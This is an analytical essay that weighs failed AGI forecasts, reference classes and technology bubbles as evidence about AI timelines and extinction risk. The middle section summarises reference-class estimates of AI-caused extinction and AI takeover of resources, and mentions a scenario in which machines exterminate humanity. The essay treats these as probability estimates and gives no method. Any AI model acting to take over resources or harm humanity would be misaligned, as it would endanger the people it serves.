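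Missed dates are even weaker evidence against risk claims than against claims that AGI is near. Simon's deadline was about as likely to pass without AGI whether AGI would be dangerous or safe, so the likelihood ratio for the claim "AGI would be dangerous" is about 1. A missed date can justify lowering the probability of a catastrophe *by a certain year*, because AGI can't cause one before it is built.

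### Eight drawers

Nobody has built AGI in seventy years of trying. This is evidence about how hard the task is rather than about the forecasters, so it would count even if no one had ever made a prediction. A puzzle about a lost letter shows why its effect is easy to misjudge.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, describe someone looking for a letter that an assistant has put away. The assistant puts letters in the desk 80% of the time and somewhere else the rest of the time. The desk has eight drawers, each with a 10% chance of holding the letter. The searcher opens four drawers and finds nothing. What are the chances now?

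One student solved the puzzle by imagining ten equally likely places for the letter, eight in the desk and two outside it. After four empty drawers, six places remain, four of them in the desk, so the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 4/6, or about 67%. But the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to about 17%, because that drawer is now one of six places instead of one of ten.

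| Drawers opened, all empty | Chance the letter is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

If finding the letter stands for building AGI, the falling number is the chance that the search will ever succeed, and the rising number is the chance that the next attempt will. Failures raise the probability of "never", but slowly until the drawers have almost run out. After four empty drawers, it has risen from 20% to 33%. A long run of failures can therefore make someone more inclined to believe both "never" and "soon" without contradiction.

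When Falk and colleagues gave versions of the puzzle to 61 students, only 12 saw that one chance falls while the other rises, and none got the numbers right. Many held one of the probabilities fixed whatever happened, and one wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Strong intuitions that seventy years of failure must settle the matter, or that AGI must be due by now, are therefore unreliable.

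The rise in the chance of success on the next try depends on the search being orderly. Falk and colleagues also consider a professor so absent-minded that she forgets which drawers she has opened and may open the same one twice. She can't rule out any drawer, so each failure lowers both chances. After four failures, the chance that the letter is in the desk is about 70%, and the chance that her next try finds it has fallen from 10% to just under 9%.

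Some failures in AI research did eliminate a possibility, and nobody now expects a chess program to turn into a general intelligence. But researchers also gave up on neural networks after 1969, and the present boom is built on them. Nobody knows how many possible approaches to AGI there are. Four failures would matter much more if there were eight approaches than if there were 800, when they would change almost nothing. Anyone who says that AGI is overdue, or that the search for it has failed, needs a reason to think that few possibilities remain.

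### Seventy years without AGI

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the rule of succession for cases where nobody knows how hard a task is. It assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first attempt every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Under these assumptions, after *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1 / (*n* + 2).

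Davidson (2021) applied this rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He counted 64 years without AGI from 1956, which gave a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. After seventy such years, the rule gives 1 in 72 for the next year and about 12% for the next ten. Counting seven failed decades instead gives nearly the same chance for the next decade, 1 in 9, or 11%.

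The rule goes badly wrong at the start, even though these numbers look sensible. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is more than even Simon promised. The answer also depends on the unit of time, and counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year chance to 99%. Davidson argues that Laplace's rule goes wrong because it bases doubt only on the failures themselves, when everyone knew in advance that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

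He kept the structure of the rule but changed its starting point. His report imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort was going into AI, and that AGI hadn't arrived. To work out a probability, this person has to choose four things:

- the chance that the first trial would succeed;
- how firmly to hold that estimate, which determines how quickly failures wear it down;
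- when serious attempts began;
- what counts as one trial, such as a year or a given increase in research effort.

With Davidson's usual setting for firmness, if the chance of success in the first year was 1/*N*, then after *n* failed years the chance for the next year is 1 / (*N* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the special case where *N* is 2. In the table below, the last column gives Davidson's results, and the middle column applies the same formula to a project that has had no failures yet.

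| Chance of success in the first year | Chance within 16 years, before any failures | Chance within 16 years, after 64 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Failure to reach AGI is strong evidence against the view of someone who expected it at once. Someone who thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take centuries has learned almost nothing from 64 years without it. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a similar point in 2012 by comparing AGI to getting heads on a coin tossed once a year. If AGI had a 10% chance each year, the probability of going 56 years without it would be 0.3%. If the chance was 1%, the wait would be unsurprising. The wait also barely distinguishes a coin that would take about 200 years to land heads from one that would take two million.

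Davidson put the chance of AGI in the first year at 1 in 300, within a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He based this on how often comparable projects have succeeded, and he calls all of his arguments for it fairly weak. The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Treating each calendar year as a trial gave about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Using each 1% increase in total research effort instead gave 8%, and using each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system gave 15%. The last two figures are higher because research effort and computing power were growing fast, so many more trials would fit into the years to 2036.

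He then gave weight to several versions and reduced the weight of those that had expected AGI by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He also tested starting with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible. With a first-year chance of AGI of 1 in 300, the 64 years without AGI raised that probability only to 23%.

Davidson concludes that the failure so far can't justify a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036, which is a problem for the track-record argument. Anyone with a much lower figure must get it mainly from having expected, before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. That expectation may be reasonable, but it needs its own defence. The failure is stronger evidence against high confidence that AGI is near. If the years of failure are counted from 1956, they tend to bring the probability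 for 2036 below 15%, however promising the research looked at first.

A believer can partly reduce this effect by arguing that serious attempts began later. Computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable only around 2000, and if AGI needs that much, the first four decades hardly count as attempts. If the chance of success in the first year is 1 in 100, moving the start to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%. A sceptic can argue instead that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Davidson answers that technology changed very slowly for most of that time. Once he adjusts for this, the millennia before 1956 amount to a few hundred trials at most, and the chance of AGI by 2036 stays between 1% and 7%.

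### What the priors leave out

The framework implausibly makes the first year of research the most likely to produce AGI, which implies that success was more likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson also tried versions in which researchers must solve several separate problems first, so the annual chance starts near zero and climbs. When he held the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two problems and 6.9% with a hundred. The flaw therefore matters less than it seems to, at least for someone who has no idea how many of the problems remain.

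A more serious objection is that the framework leaves out what people know about current AI. Its person in isolation has never seen an AI system and doesn't know what current ones can do or how fast they are improving. Davidson lists this among the framework's weaknesses and says that for some people this evidence is the most important there is. The evidence can point either way. In 2021 he thought it should lower the near-term figures, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. To allow for this, he assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, which lowered his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

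Readers can update this starting point on direct evidence, using the same multiplication as before. For example, FrontierMath scores rose steeply during 2026. A reader who thinks such a rise is ten times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 than if it isn't should go from 4.6% to about 33%. A reader who thinks it is only twice as likely, perhaps because machines can check mathematics unusually easily, should go to about 9%. The failed predictions of the 1960s are almost no help in choosing between those two ratios.

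## What AI should be compared with

Davidson based his starting figure of 1 in 300 on how often comparable projects had succeeded, so he first had to decide which projects were comparable. Anyone who estimates a probability from past cases has to make a choice like this, and the estimate can depend heavily on it. Suppose 2% of a city's drivers crash in a given year, compared with 5% of those under 25 and 1% of those who drive a certain small car. A 23-year-old in the city who drives that car belongs to all three groups. Her insurer can't determine from these figures alone whether her chance of a crash is 1%, 2% or 5%.

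This is the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases treated as similar to the case at hand. Philosophers usually see it as a problem for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that rival interpretations of probability, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief, have their own versions of the problem.

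Insurers cope with the reference class problem because they cover thousands of drivers and can see how their predictions turn out. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. The arrival of AGI is a single case, and people who argue about it mostly choose from four reference classes.

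| Reference class | What it makes likely | Main reason to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Past forecasts of AGI | The next date someone names will pass without AGI | Every such forecast must fail until the first one comes true |
| Past predictions of doom | AI will do far less harm than people fear | People tend to pick the examples because they failed |
| Past inventions that looked threatening | Extinction is unlikely, with a chance of roughly 0.6% to 6% | The figure depends on what counts as a threatening invention |
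| The arrival of more capable species | AI will take over many resources, and extinction is a serious possibility | People can design AI, whereas mammoths had no say in what humans were like |

The success rate of AGI forecasts has to be zero until AGI exists, just as the success rate of forecasts of powered flight was zero until 1903. A wider class that includes everything AI's founders said computers would do contains some successes, such as chess and the proof of important theorems, though these came decades late. So the same history can support the conclusion that these forecasts never come true or that they come true late, depending on which forecasts are counted.

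### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff combined many reference classes. He used dozens of figures from past cases to estimate the chance that superhuman AGI would cause human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that it would come to control. He then averaged the results, giving more weight to the comparisons he found more convincing, above all the arrival of intelligent species. The table shows his figures for extinction within fifty years.

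| Group of past cases | Lowest and highest figures | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species wiped out by a more capable species | 0% to 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with a serious defect | almost 0% to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0% to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0% to 0.06% | 0.005% |

He concluded that reasonable ways of combining these classes put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His overall average was about 4% using an arithmetic mean and about 0.03% using a geometric mean. The largest figures pull up an arithmetic mean, while a geometric mean gives small ones much more influence. For example, the arithmetic mean of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000 is about 5%, but their geometric mean is 0.1%. So people who agree on every class and every weight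 could still reach estimates that differ a hundredfold.

The 67% in the top row is the share of large-animal genera that died out soon after humans reached them. The share of species is 50%. But humans may be an unusual case. There are eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average great ape species wiped out about 6% of large animal species. If the class includes all 450 or so primate species, the figure drops to 0.1%. He also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

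The comparison is also difficult because humans took tens of thousands of years to do this damage. Freitas-Groff partly measured time in computation instead of years. He estimated a chance of about 25% that, within ten years of superhuman AI, AI systems would perform as many computations as all human brains had by the time the large animals disappeared. He also gave weight to the possibility that AI would change the world no faster than a biological species does, in which case almost nothing would happen in fifty years.

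His estimates for control of resources are much higher, from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. He bases them on figures such as the half of the world's land that humans use, the share of wealth that companies and governments hold, and the share of work that machines could automate. Control in this sense needn't be a disaster, since an AI that ran a third of the economy exactly as people wished would also count. He therefore expects the risk of a permanent loss of human control to fall between his estimates for extinction and for control of resources.

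The estimate from past inventions is simple enough to work through. It starts from what statisticians call a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which treats the unknown rate of extinction per invention as most likely to be close to 0 or close to 1. If *n* threatening inventions have appeared and none has caused extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is:

*0.5 / (n + 1)*

The estimate changes about eightfold depending on what counts as one threatening invention. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those he could imagine leading to a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Grouping them into distinct categories gives nine, for an estimate of 0.5/10, or 5%. Counting them one by one gives about 81, for an estimate of 0.5/82, or 0.6%.

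The estimate also depends on the prior, since Laplace's rule of succession gives 9% instead of 5% for nine inventions. Both rules would have given the first threatening invention a 50% chance of ending humanity. Freitas-Groff suggests treating these results as something like an upper bound, partly because they ignore the hundreds of thousands of years humans have already survived.

Some well-known estimates are higher than anything in Freitas-Groff's range. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. These figures don't all refer to 2070, so the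 comparison is rough. Still, someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in three, or at one in a million, can't derive that figure from Freitas-Groff's averages and needs reasons specific to AI.

### Whether any class will do

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that human extinction caused by AI has no usable reference class. They place predictions on a scale according to how closely past cases resemble the new one. Coin tosses are at one end, followed by car accidents, where a different choice of data might change an insurer's estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to match with past cases. A Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but one could still compare it with failed negotiations or with countries leaving treaties. They place extinction by AI much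 further along the scale. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these comparisons shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

They grant that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", and that past breakthroughs and catastrophes can offer qualitative insight. They object to numerical estimates, especially ones that governments might use to justify restricting AI. They accept such estimates for asteroid strikes, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones occur. Nothing similar exists for AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records on other questions. Participants spent months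 trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A forecaster's record can't settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. The second forecaster greatly exaggerates rare dangers, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing this reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring method and about a trillion with another. This gives some mathematical support to Mueller's complaint about people who predict a 10% chance of extinction. Humanity's survival so far can't show that they were wrong.

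Defenders of such forecasts answer that people have to make decisions about unprecedented events, and that a number is clearer than a word like "negligible", which readers interpret differently. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, but governments still had to judge whether the fighting in Ukraine could lead to a second. Numbers also show how opinion changes as news comes in. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, when some commentators still said there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

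The Ukraine example shows that an unusual event can be predictable. But those forecasters could follow troop movements and diplomacy, and they learned within weeks whether they were right. People forecasting extinction by AI have neither advantage. The defence therefore answers the claim that such estimates are pointless, but not the narrower claim that they are too unreliable to justify costly laws. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is hard to know if the risk is as difficult to assess as they believe.

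If AI has no suitable reference class, the track-record argument loses most of its force against risk claims. Someone who rejects the extinction of mammoths as a guide to AI because AI is too different can't then use the failed famine predictions of the 1960s as one, since both comparisons estimate the danger from a class of past cases. Without such a class, the risk is unknown, which doesn't mean it is low.

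Narayanan and Kapoor fill this gap by arguing that people who want the state to restrict others' freedom must justify the estimates they rely on. That may be good politics, but it isn't evidence about how large the risk is. The track-record argument is stronger against claims about dates. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can usefully forecast AI milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, and that success with some milestones is evidence of skill with others. By the same reasoning, we should put less trust in the next forecast from someone who keeps getting milestones wrong.

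### Predictions of doom as a class

Many critics of risk claims nevertheless treat failed predictions of doom as the natural comparison for AI. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI "the latest in a series of panics". Its examples include a 1964 magazine article announcing an age of famine. It also cites warnings in the early 1970s that the Earth could not sustain four billion people, though the population is now eight billion and obesity is widespread.

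Mueller also cites people whose judgement others had reason to respect. The American diplomat Joseph Grew thought a future war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world", and the historian Arnold Toynbee expected wars to keep getting worse after 1945. *The Fate of the Earth*, a bestseller of 1982, said that humanity would soon have to choose between getting rid of nuclear weapons and dying out. Instead, the Cold War ended with almost no fighting between the great powers. People then became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism, and later about AI.

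Ben Landau-Taylor makes a fuller case in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He finds no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation until just after the First World War, and an almost unbroken series of such fears since. They include bombing from the air, radioactive fallout, overpopulation, the exhaustion of raw materials, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming. In his account most of them develop in the same way:

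1. Researchers describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and within their stated assumptions they are usually right.
2. Some of them illustrate the danger with a vivid scenario set in the next decade or two, and are careful to call it only a possibility.
3. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the scenario without the caveats.
4. The public waits for twenty or thirty years and then loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

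Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake is to move from "this is possible" to "this will happen soon" without an adequate argument, and that people who predict an AI catastrophe are repeating it. His example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with two endings, in one of which machines exterminate humanity. *AI 2027* later added a note explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI, but that its median dates ranged from 2028 to 2032.

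The pattern is a good reason not to treat the popularity of a frightening scenario as evidence for it. If the public takes up such stories whether or not the danger is real, then a story's spread is very weak evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. But a reader who discounts the popularity of AI fears should still believe whatever the technical arguments justify. Landau-Taylor largely accepts this. He writes that technology's power to destroy does grow over time, and that individual predictions deserve attention "on their technical merits".

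The class also contains far fewer independent cases than it seems to if, as Landau-Taylor argues, most of these fears grew out of a single change of mood after 1918. Some of the fears were also partly right. The politicians who feared air raids in 1932 overestimated what bombing would do to civilisation, but they correctly predicted that cities would be bombed. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, which Landau-Taylor compares to the toll of the Thirty Years' War.

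In other cases people removed the danger. Rich countries in the 1970s required factories to clean up their waste, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A warning that something terrible will happen unless people act isn't wrong if people act and it doesn't happen. Mueller himself agrees with a newspaper editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. That is a reason for hope about AI, but only if enough people think AI is dangerous enough to restrain.

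### Coffee, tobacco and the missing count

A shorter version of the argument compares AI with coffee. Rulers once feared that coffee would cause serious trouble, it turned out to be fine, and so AI will be fine too. Stated this way, the argument is weak, because everyone already knew that people sometimes worry about nothing. The example is meant to remind listeners of many similar panics and suggest that AI is probably another.

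Arguing from past warnings that failed could be reasonable if someone had counted the cases. Suppose a critic lists 45 warnings that didn't come true. If the archives also contain five that did, 10% of the warnings were right. If they contain 500 that did, 92% were right. The critic's list would be the same either way, so we can't use it to tell which rate is correct. To find the rate, someone would have to collect warnings without knowing how they turned out, and decide in advance what counted as coming true.

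Some people warned about tobacco and leaded petrol long before governments did much about them, and both did enormous harm. But those examples don't show how often such warnings are right, either. People worried about AI make the same mistake when they cite Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Experts can be wrong to call something impossible, but they were right about perpetual motion machines, so Rutherford's error doesn't show how often such judgments are wrong.

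*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) uses a rival reference class, the failed predictions of sceptics. Alexander recalls a 2022 debate about language models that couldn't add one trophy to two. He expected larger models to overcome such problems, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by 2026 an OpenAI model had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. This is a fair point against Pinker's forecasts about AI's abilities. But as evidence about sceptics in general, it has the same flaw as the coffee story, because an opponent chose the examples. It also concerns only what AI can do, and a highly capable AI could still be safe.

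Some of the warnings that people now laugh at correctly predicted specific effects. Kings disliked coffee houses because they thought people would plot revolution there, and people did. Weavers said they would lose work to machines, and they did. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates worries that writing will weaken people's memories, and few people today can recite an epic poem. But the warnings were wrong about how bad the results would be overall, or about what people would gain in return, such as books, which most people would not give up for better memories.

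The record of past warnings gives only limited support to believers in AI risk. If those warnings tended to be right about the kind of change but overstated its size, the same pattern would suggest that AI will cause serious disruption but stop well short of extinction. The record doesn't help critics much either, because a weaver who lost his living in the 1810s would not have agreed that the alarm was false, and whether a warning counts as a failure often depends on whose losses one includes.

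### Records that only survivors can keep

Nobody could ever list a prediction of extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to list it. Suppose 1,000 planets each go through nine threatening inventions. If each invention has a 40% chance of killing everyone, about ten planets will survive all nine. If the chance is 1%, about 914 will. Whatever the risk was, historians on every surviving planet will find that nine inventions appeared and none caused extinction. The 5% estimate above is based on this same record.

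People disagree about whether this makes the record worthless. Suppose the two kinds of planet started out in equal numbers, and a survivor doesn't know which kind she lives on. Of the 924 surviving planets, 914 are the safer kind, so she can be about 99% sure that hers is too. But suppose there is only one planet, and the question is how dangerous its inventions were. Then one could argue that she can learn nothing from a clean record, because she wouldn't have been alive to see any other kind.

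Freitas-Groff raises this problem mainly for natural threats such as asteroids and exploding stars. Intelligent life takes a very long time to evolve, so wherever it exists, such disasters must have been rare or have missed. He thinks the effect is weaker for dangers people have created recently, because it has had much less time to operate.

This bias can't excuse failed predictions of famine, war or economic collapse. Plenty of people would have survived the mass starvation that the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s and written about it, so anyone could see that the prediction had failed. The bias also does little to distort the record of other species, because humans were there to dig up the bones. Researchers can count both the large animals that died out after people arrived and those that lived, but no one will ever be able to make such a count for humanity.

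## Investment booms, busts and technologies that lasted

Railways and the internet were both over-hyped, and both changed the world after ruining many of their investors. Some people who agree that AI is over-hyped therefore don't count this against it, because they see a boom and a crash as a normal stage in the life of an important technology. But people remember railways and the internet because they lasted.

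### Britain's railway mania

British railway companies in the 1840s had to get Parliament's permission for each new line because they needed the power to force landowners to sell. Parliament authorised 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. By 1850 the figure had fallen to 8 miles. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) estimates that investment peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the government's entire budget was about £50 million. Nearly all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters.

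Between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, an index of railway shares fell by 64%. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, argues that the main cause was that new lines cost more and earned less than promoters had forecast. Promoters had said the lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year, or 10% of the cost. The lines actually cost £30,000 to £40,000 a mile and mostly brought in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year, or 2.5% to 5% of the cost, before the companies had paid for coal or staff. Many people blamed fraud, and George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, had stolen from his shareholders, but Odlyzko considers fraud a lesser cause.

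| Year | Miles in service | Revenue per mile | Total revenue (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,536 | £3,470 | £8.8 million |
| 1848 | 5,127 | £2,560 | £13.1 million |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £2,080 | £13.8 million |

Customers were spending over 50% more on railways in 1850 than in 1845, but the companies had built so much track that each mile earned far less. In 1855 *The Economist* called the railways an honour to the age mechanically, but wrote that "commercially, they are great failures". By 1860 most people accepted that railways were helping the economy to grow. According to *Railway mania of the 1860s*, almost nobody wanted to buy ordinary shares in the railways, even though everybody wanted the railways themselves. The network reached about 20,000 miles around 1914.

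Investors in the 1840s were misled partly by the success of an earlier boom. Britain had a railway mania in the 1830s, about half the size of the later one, which Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes as wildly speculative and profitable. It seemed to collapse in 1837, but within a few years the lines were paying well. The pamphleteer Richard Cort had spent the 1830s warning that railways were financial failures that faked their accounts. In 1845, anyone who judged the sceptics by their record would have ignored them just when they were about to be right. Cort kept quiet through the second mania and claimed vindication only after Hudson's frauds came out in 1849.

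The later usefulness of railways also doesn't prove that the manias were worthwhile. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, cites Odlyzko's view that the 1860s mania was a disaster for investors and that its benefits to society may not have outweighed their losses.

### The internet bubble

The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, rose from about 750 at the start of 1995 to 5,048 in March 2000, then fell 78% to 1,114 by October 2002. It did not pass its 2000 peak until 2015. In 1999 and 2000, about 850 American companies of all kinds went public, raising roughly $130 billion.

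Telecoms companies also spent heavily on equipment and licences. Odlyzko estimates that long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States cost on the order of $100 billion, and that European companies paid about €100 billion for the right to run 3G mobile networks. Executives at WorldCom, a large telecoms company, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a rate that would multiply it about 300,000-fold in five years. Traffic was actually doubling roughly every year, or growing about 32-fold in five years. That was still very fast, but too slow to fill most of the new fibre, which went unused for years. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 after an accounting fraud.

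The internet kept growing through the crash. About 400 million people used it in 2000, and more than five billion do now. Amazon's shares lost over 90% of their value between late 1999 and the autumn of 2001, but it later became one of the largest companies in the world. Webvan, which delivered groceries ordered online, went bankrupt in 2001, about twenty years before millions of households were buying their groceries that way.

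### Why speculation might come first

The economist Carlota Perez offered an explanation in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She counted five technological revolutions since the 1770s, including steam and railways, mass production and information technology, and argued that each went through a similar sequence:

1. A group of new technologies appears at a time when older industries offer investors few good opportunities.
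2. Early successes attract a flood of money. Share prices lose touch with profits, and speculators pay for far more infrastructure than a cautious lender would.
3. Prices crash, and many of the owners go bankrupt. Other companies buy what they built cheaply, and governments write new rules for the industry.
4. Businesses reorganise around the technology, and it spreads through the rest of the economy.

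Perez called the years before the crash "installation" and the years after it "deployment". In her account, speculation has a useful role. A railway is worth much more when it connects to other railways, but the company that builds the first line can't collect most of that benefit. A sensible investor may therefore wait for others to begin, but overexcited investors don't. After the internet crash, companies could buy bandwidth very cheaply on networks that investors had funded during the bubble.

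But speculation isn't the only way to build a network. Odlyzko notes that outside Britain, governments helped pay for railways nearly everywhere. A larger problem is that Perez started from five technologies that had transformed the economy and looked back at how investors behaved. Because this method leaves out any technology that had a bubble and then disappeared, it can show that great technologies often have bubbles, but not that a technology with a bubble will probably be great.

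### Testing the pattern

Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch tested part of the pattern in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), using 88 major innovations from a period of about 150 years. Unlike most historians of bubbles, they included technologies that never had one, and they found that many important inventions spread without a mania. Four conditions made a bubble more likely:

- People were very uncertain about how the technology would make money, or for whom.
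- Investors could buy shares in companies that did little else.
- Many inexperienced investors were in the market.
- The technology lent itself to a good story.

None of these conditions measures how well the technology works. If Goldfarb and Kirsch are right, a bubble is mainly evidence about investors and the shares on offer, so both sides should be wary of treating one as a sign that AI is empty or that it is the next railway. Their sample consists of major innovations, so we can't use it to estimate how often hyped technologies fail.

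The research company Gartner has published its "hype cycle" since 1995, a chart in which expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb slowly to a plateau of ordinary use. Each year Gartner places dozens of technologies along the curve.

The investor Michael Mullany found more than 200 technologies on the charts for emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. Only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, had moved along the curve roughly as expected, while more than 50 appeared in a single year and never again. In a similar exercise in 2024, *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle from excitement to disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that reach the disappointment stage never recover.

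These estimates are rough because Gartner sometimes renames a technology or merges it with another, which looks like a disappearance, and because its charts include minor products that aren't comparable to electricity. They still undermine the reassuring claim that technologies usually recover from a bust. If AI suffered a collapse in expectations and we knew nothing else about it, we would put its chance of recovery at about 40% based on this record. Anyone who thinks the chance is much higher needs evidence about AI itself.

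Some of the technologies that didn't recover had serious backers. During the railway mania, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built a line in Devon on which air pressure in a pipe between the rails pushed the trains. He abandoned the system in 1848 after about a year. The US government spent about 15 years and $1 billion trying to develop nuclear-powered aeroplanes before President Kennedy cancelled the work in 1961, and none flew on nuclear power.

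A more recent case is cellulosic fuel, which companies hoped to make from wood, grass and farm waste. In 2007 the US Congress set a target of 16 billion gallons a year by 2022. One company, KiOR, raised about $150 million on the stock market in 2011 to turn wood chips into fuel, and was bankrupt by the end of 2014. For 2022, regulators required only 0.63 billion gallons, and the industry met nearly all of that with gas from sources such as landfills.

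### Three different failures

People who call a technology "hype" may mean that its investors will lose money, that it won't arrive by the promised date, or that it will never do what its promoters said. These failures often occur separately.

| Case | Did backers lose money? | Did it arrive on time? | Did it arrive at all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Online grocery shopping, 1990s | Yes | No | Yes, about 20 years later |
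| Simon's computer chess champion | It had no investors to speak of | No, 30 years late | Yes |
| Cellulosic fuel | Yes | No | Not on the promised scale |
| Nuclear-powered aeroplanes | Yes, mainly taxpayers | No | No |

Railway shareholders in the 1840s understood what trains could do but misjudged what people would pay to use them. Simon misjudged the difficulty of a technical problem, and no fortunes depended on his forecast. An investment bust in AI would therefore be a different kind of event from the failed forecasts of the 1960s, and shouldn't simply be counted with them.

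### What an AI bust would establish

The present boom is large enough to make a bust plausible. *Fortune* reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million and had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its stock market listing that month. A listing also lets the public buy shares in a company that does little except AI, which is one of Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions for a bubble.

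Revenue is $17 billion a quarter, so the valuation equals about 21 years of revenue and the spending commitments about 13 years. Whether those figures are reckless depends on growth. Revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter. If it kept growing at that rate for four more quarters, it would reach about $79 billion a quarter, and the commitments would equal less than three years of revenue. If growth slowed to 10% a quarter over the same period, revenue would reach about $25 billion a quarter, and the commitments would equal nine years of revenue.

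Growth of 10% a quarter is still 46% a year, which few large companies have ever managed. Anthropic's shareholders could therefore lose a lot of money while its customers used more AI than ever. Competition could have the same effect. If several companies sell similarly good models, prices may fall so far that most of the benefit goes to users, as it did to railway passengers.

A bust would show that investors had paid too much, but it would be weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. A company on the verge of AGI should find plenty of customers, so a bust is probably more likely if AGI is far off. If it is twice as likely in that case, a reader who gave AGI by 2036 a 33% chance should lower that to 20%. A bust could also delay AGI, because AI companies rely on investors' money for computing power and would have to train fewer and smaller models without it.

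A crash in AI investment would be very poor evidence that machines will never match people. The existing models would work as well after the crash as before it. The expert-system companies of the 1980s did fail partly because their product couldn't do what they had promised, but people learned this by using the programs, and could have learned it whatever happened to the share price. Risk claims would also be largely unaffected, since whether a system is dangerous doesn't depend on whether its maker is profitable.

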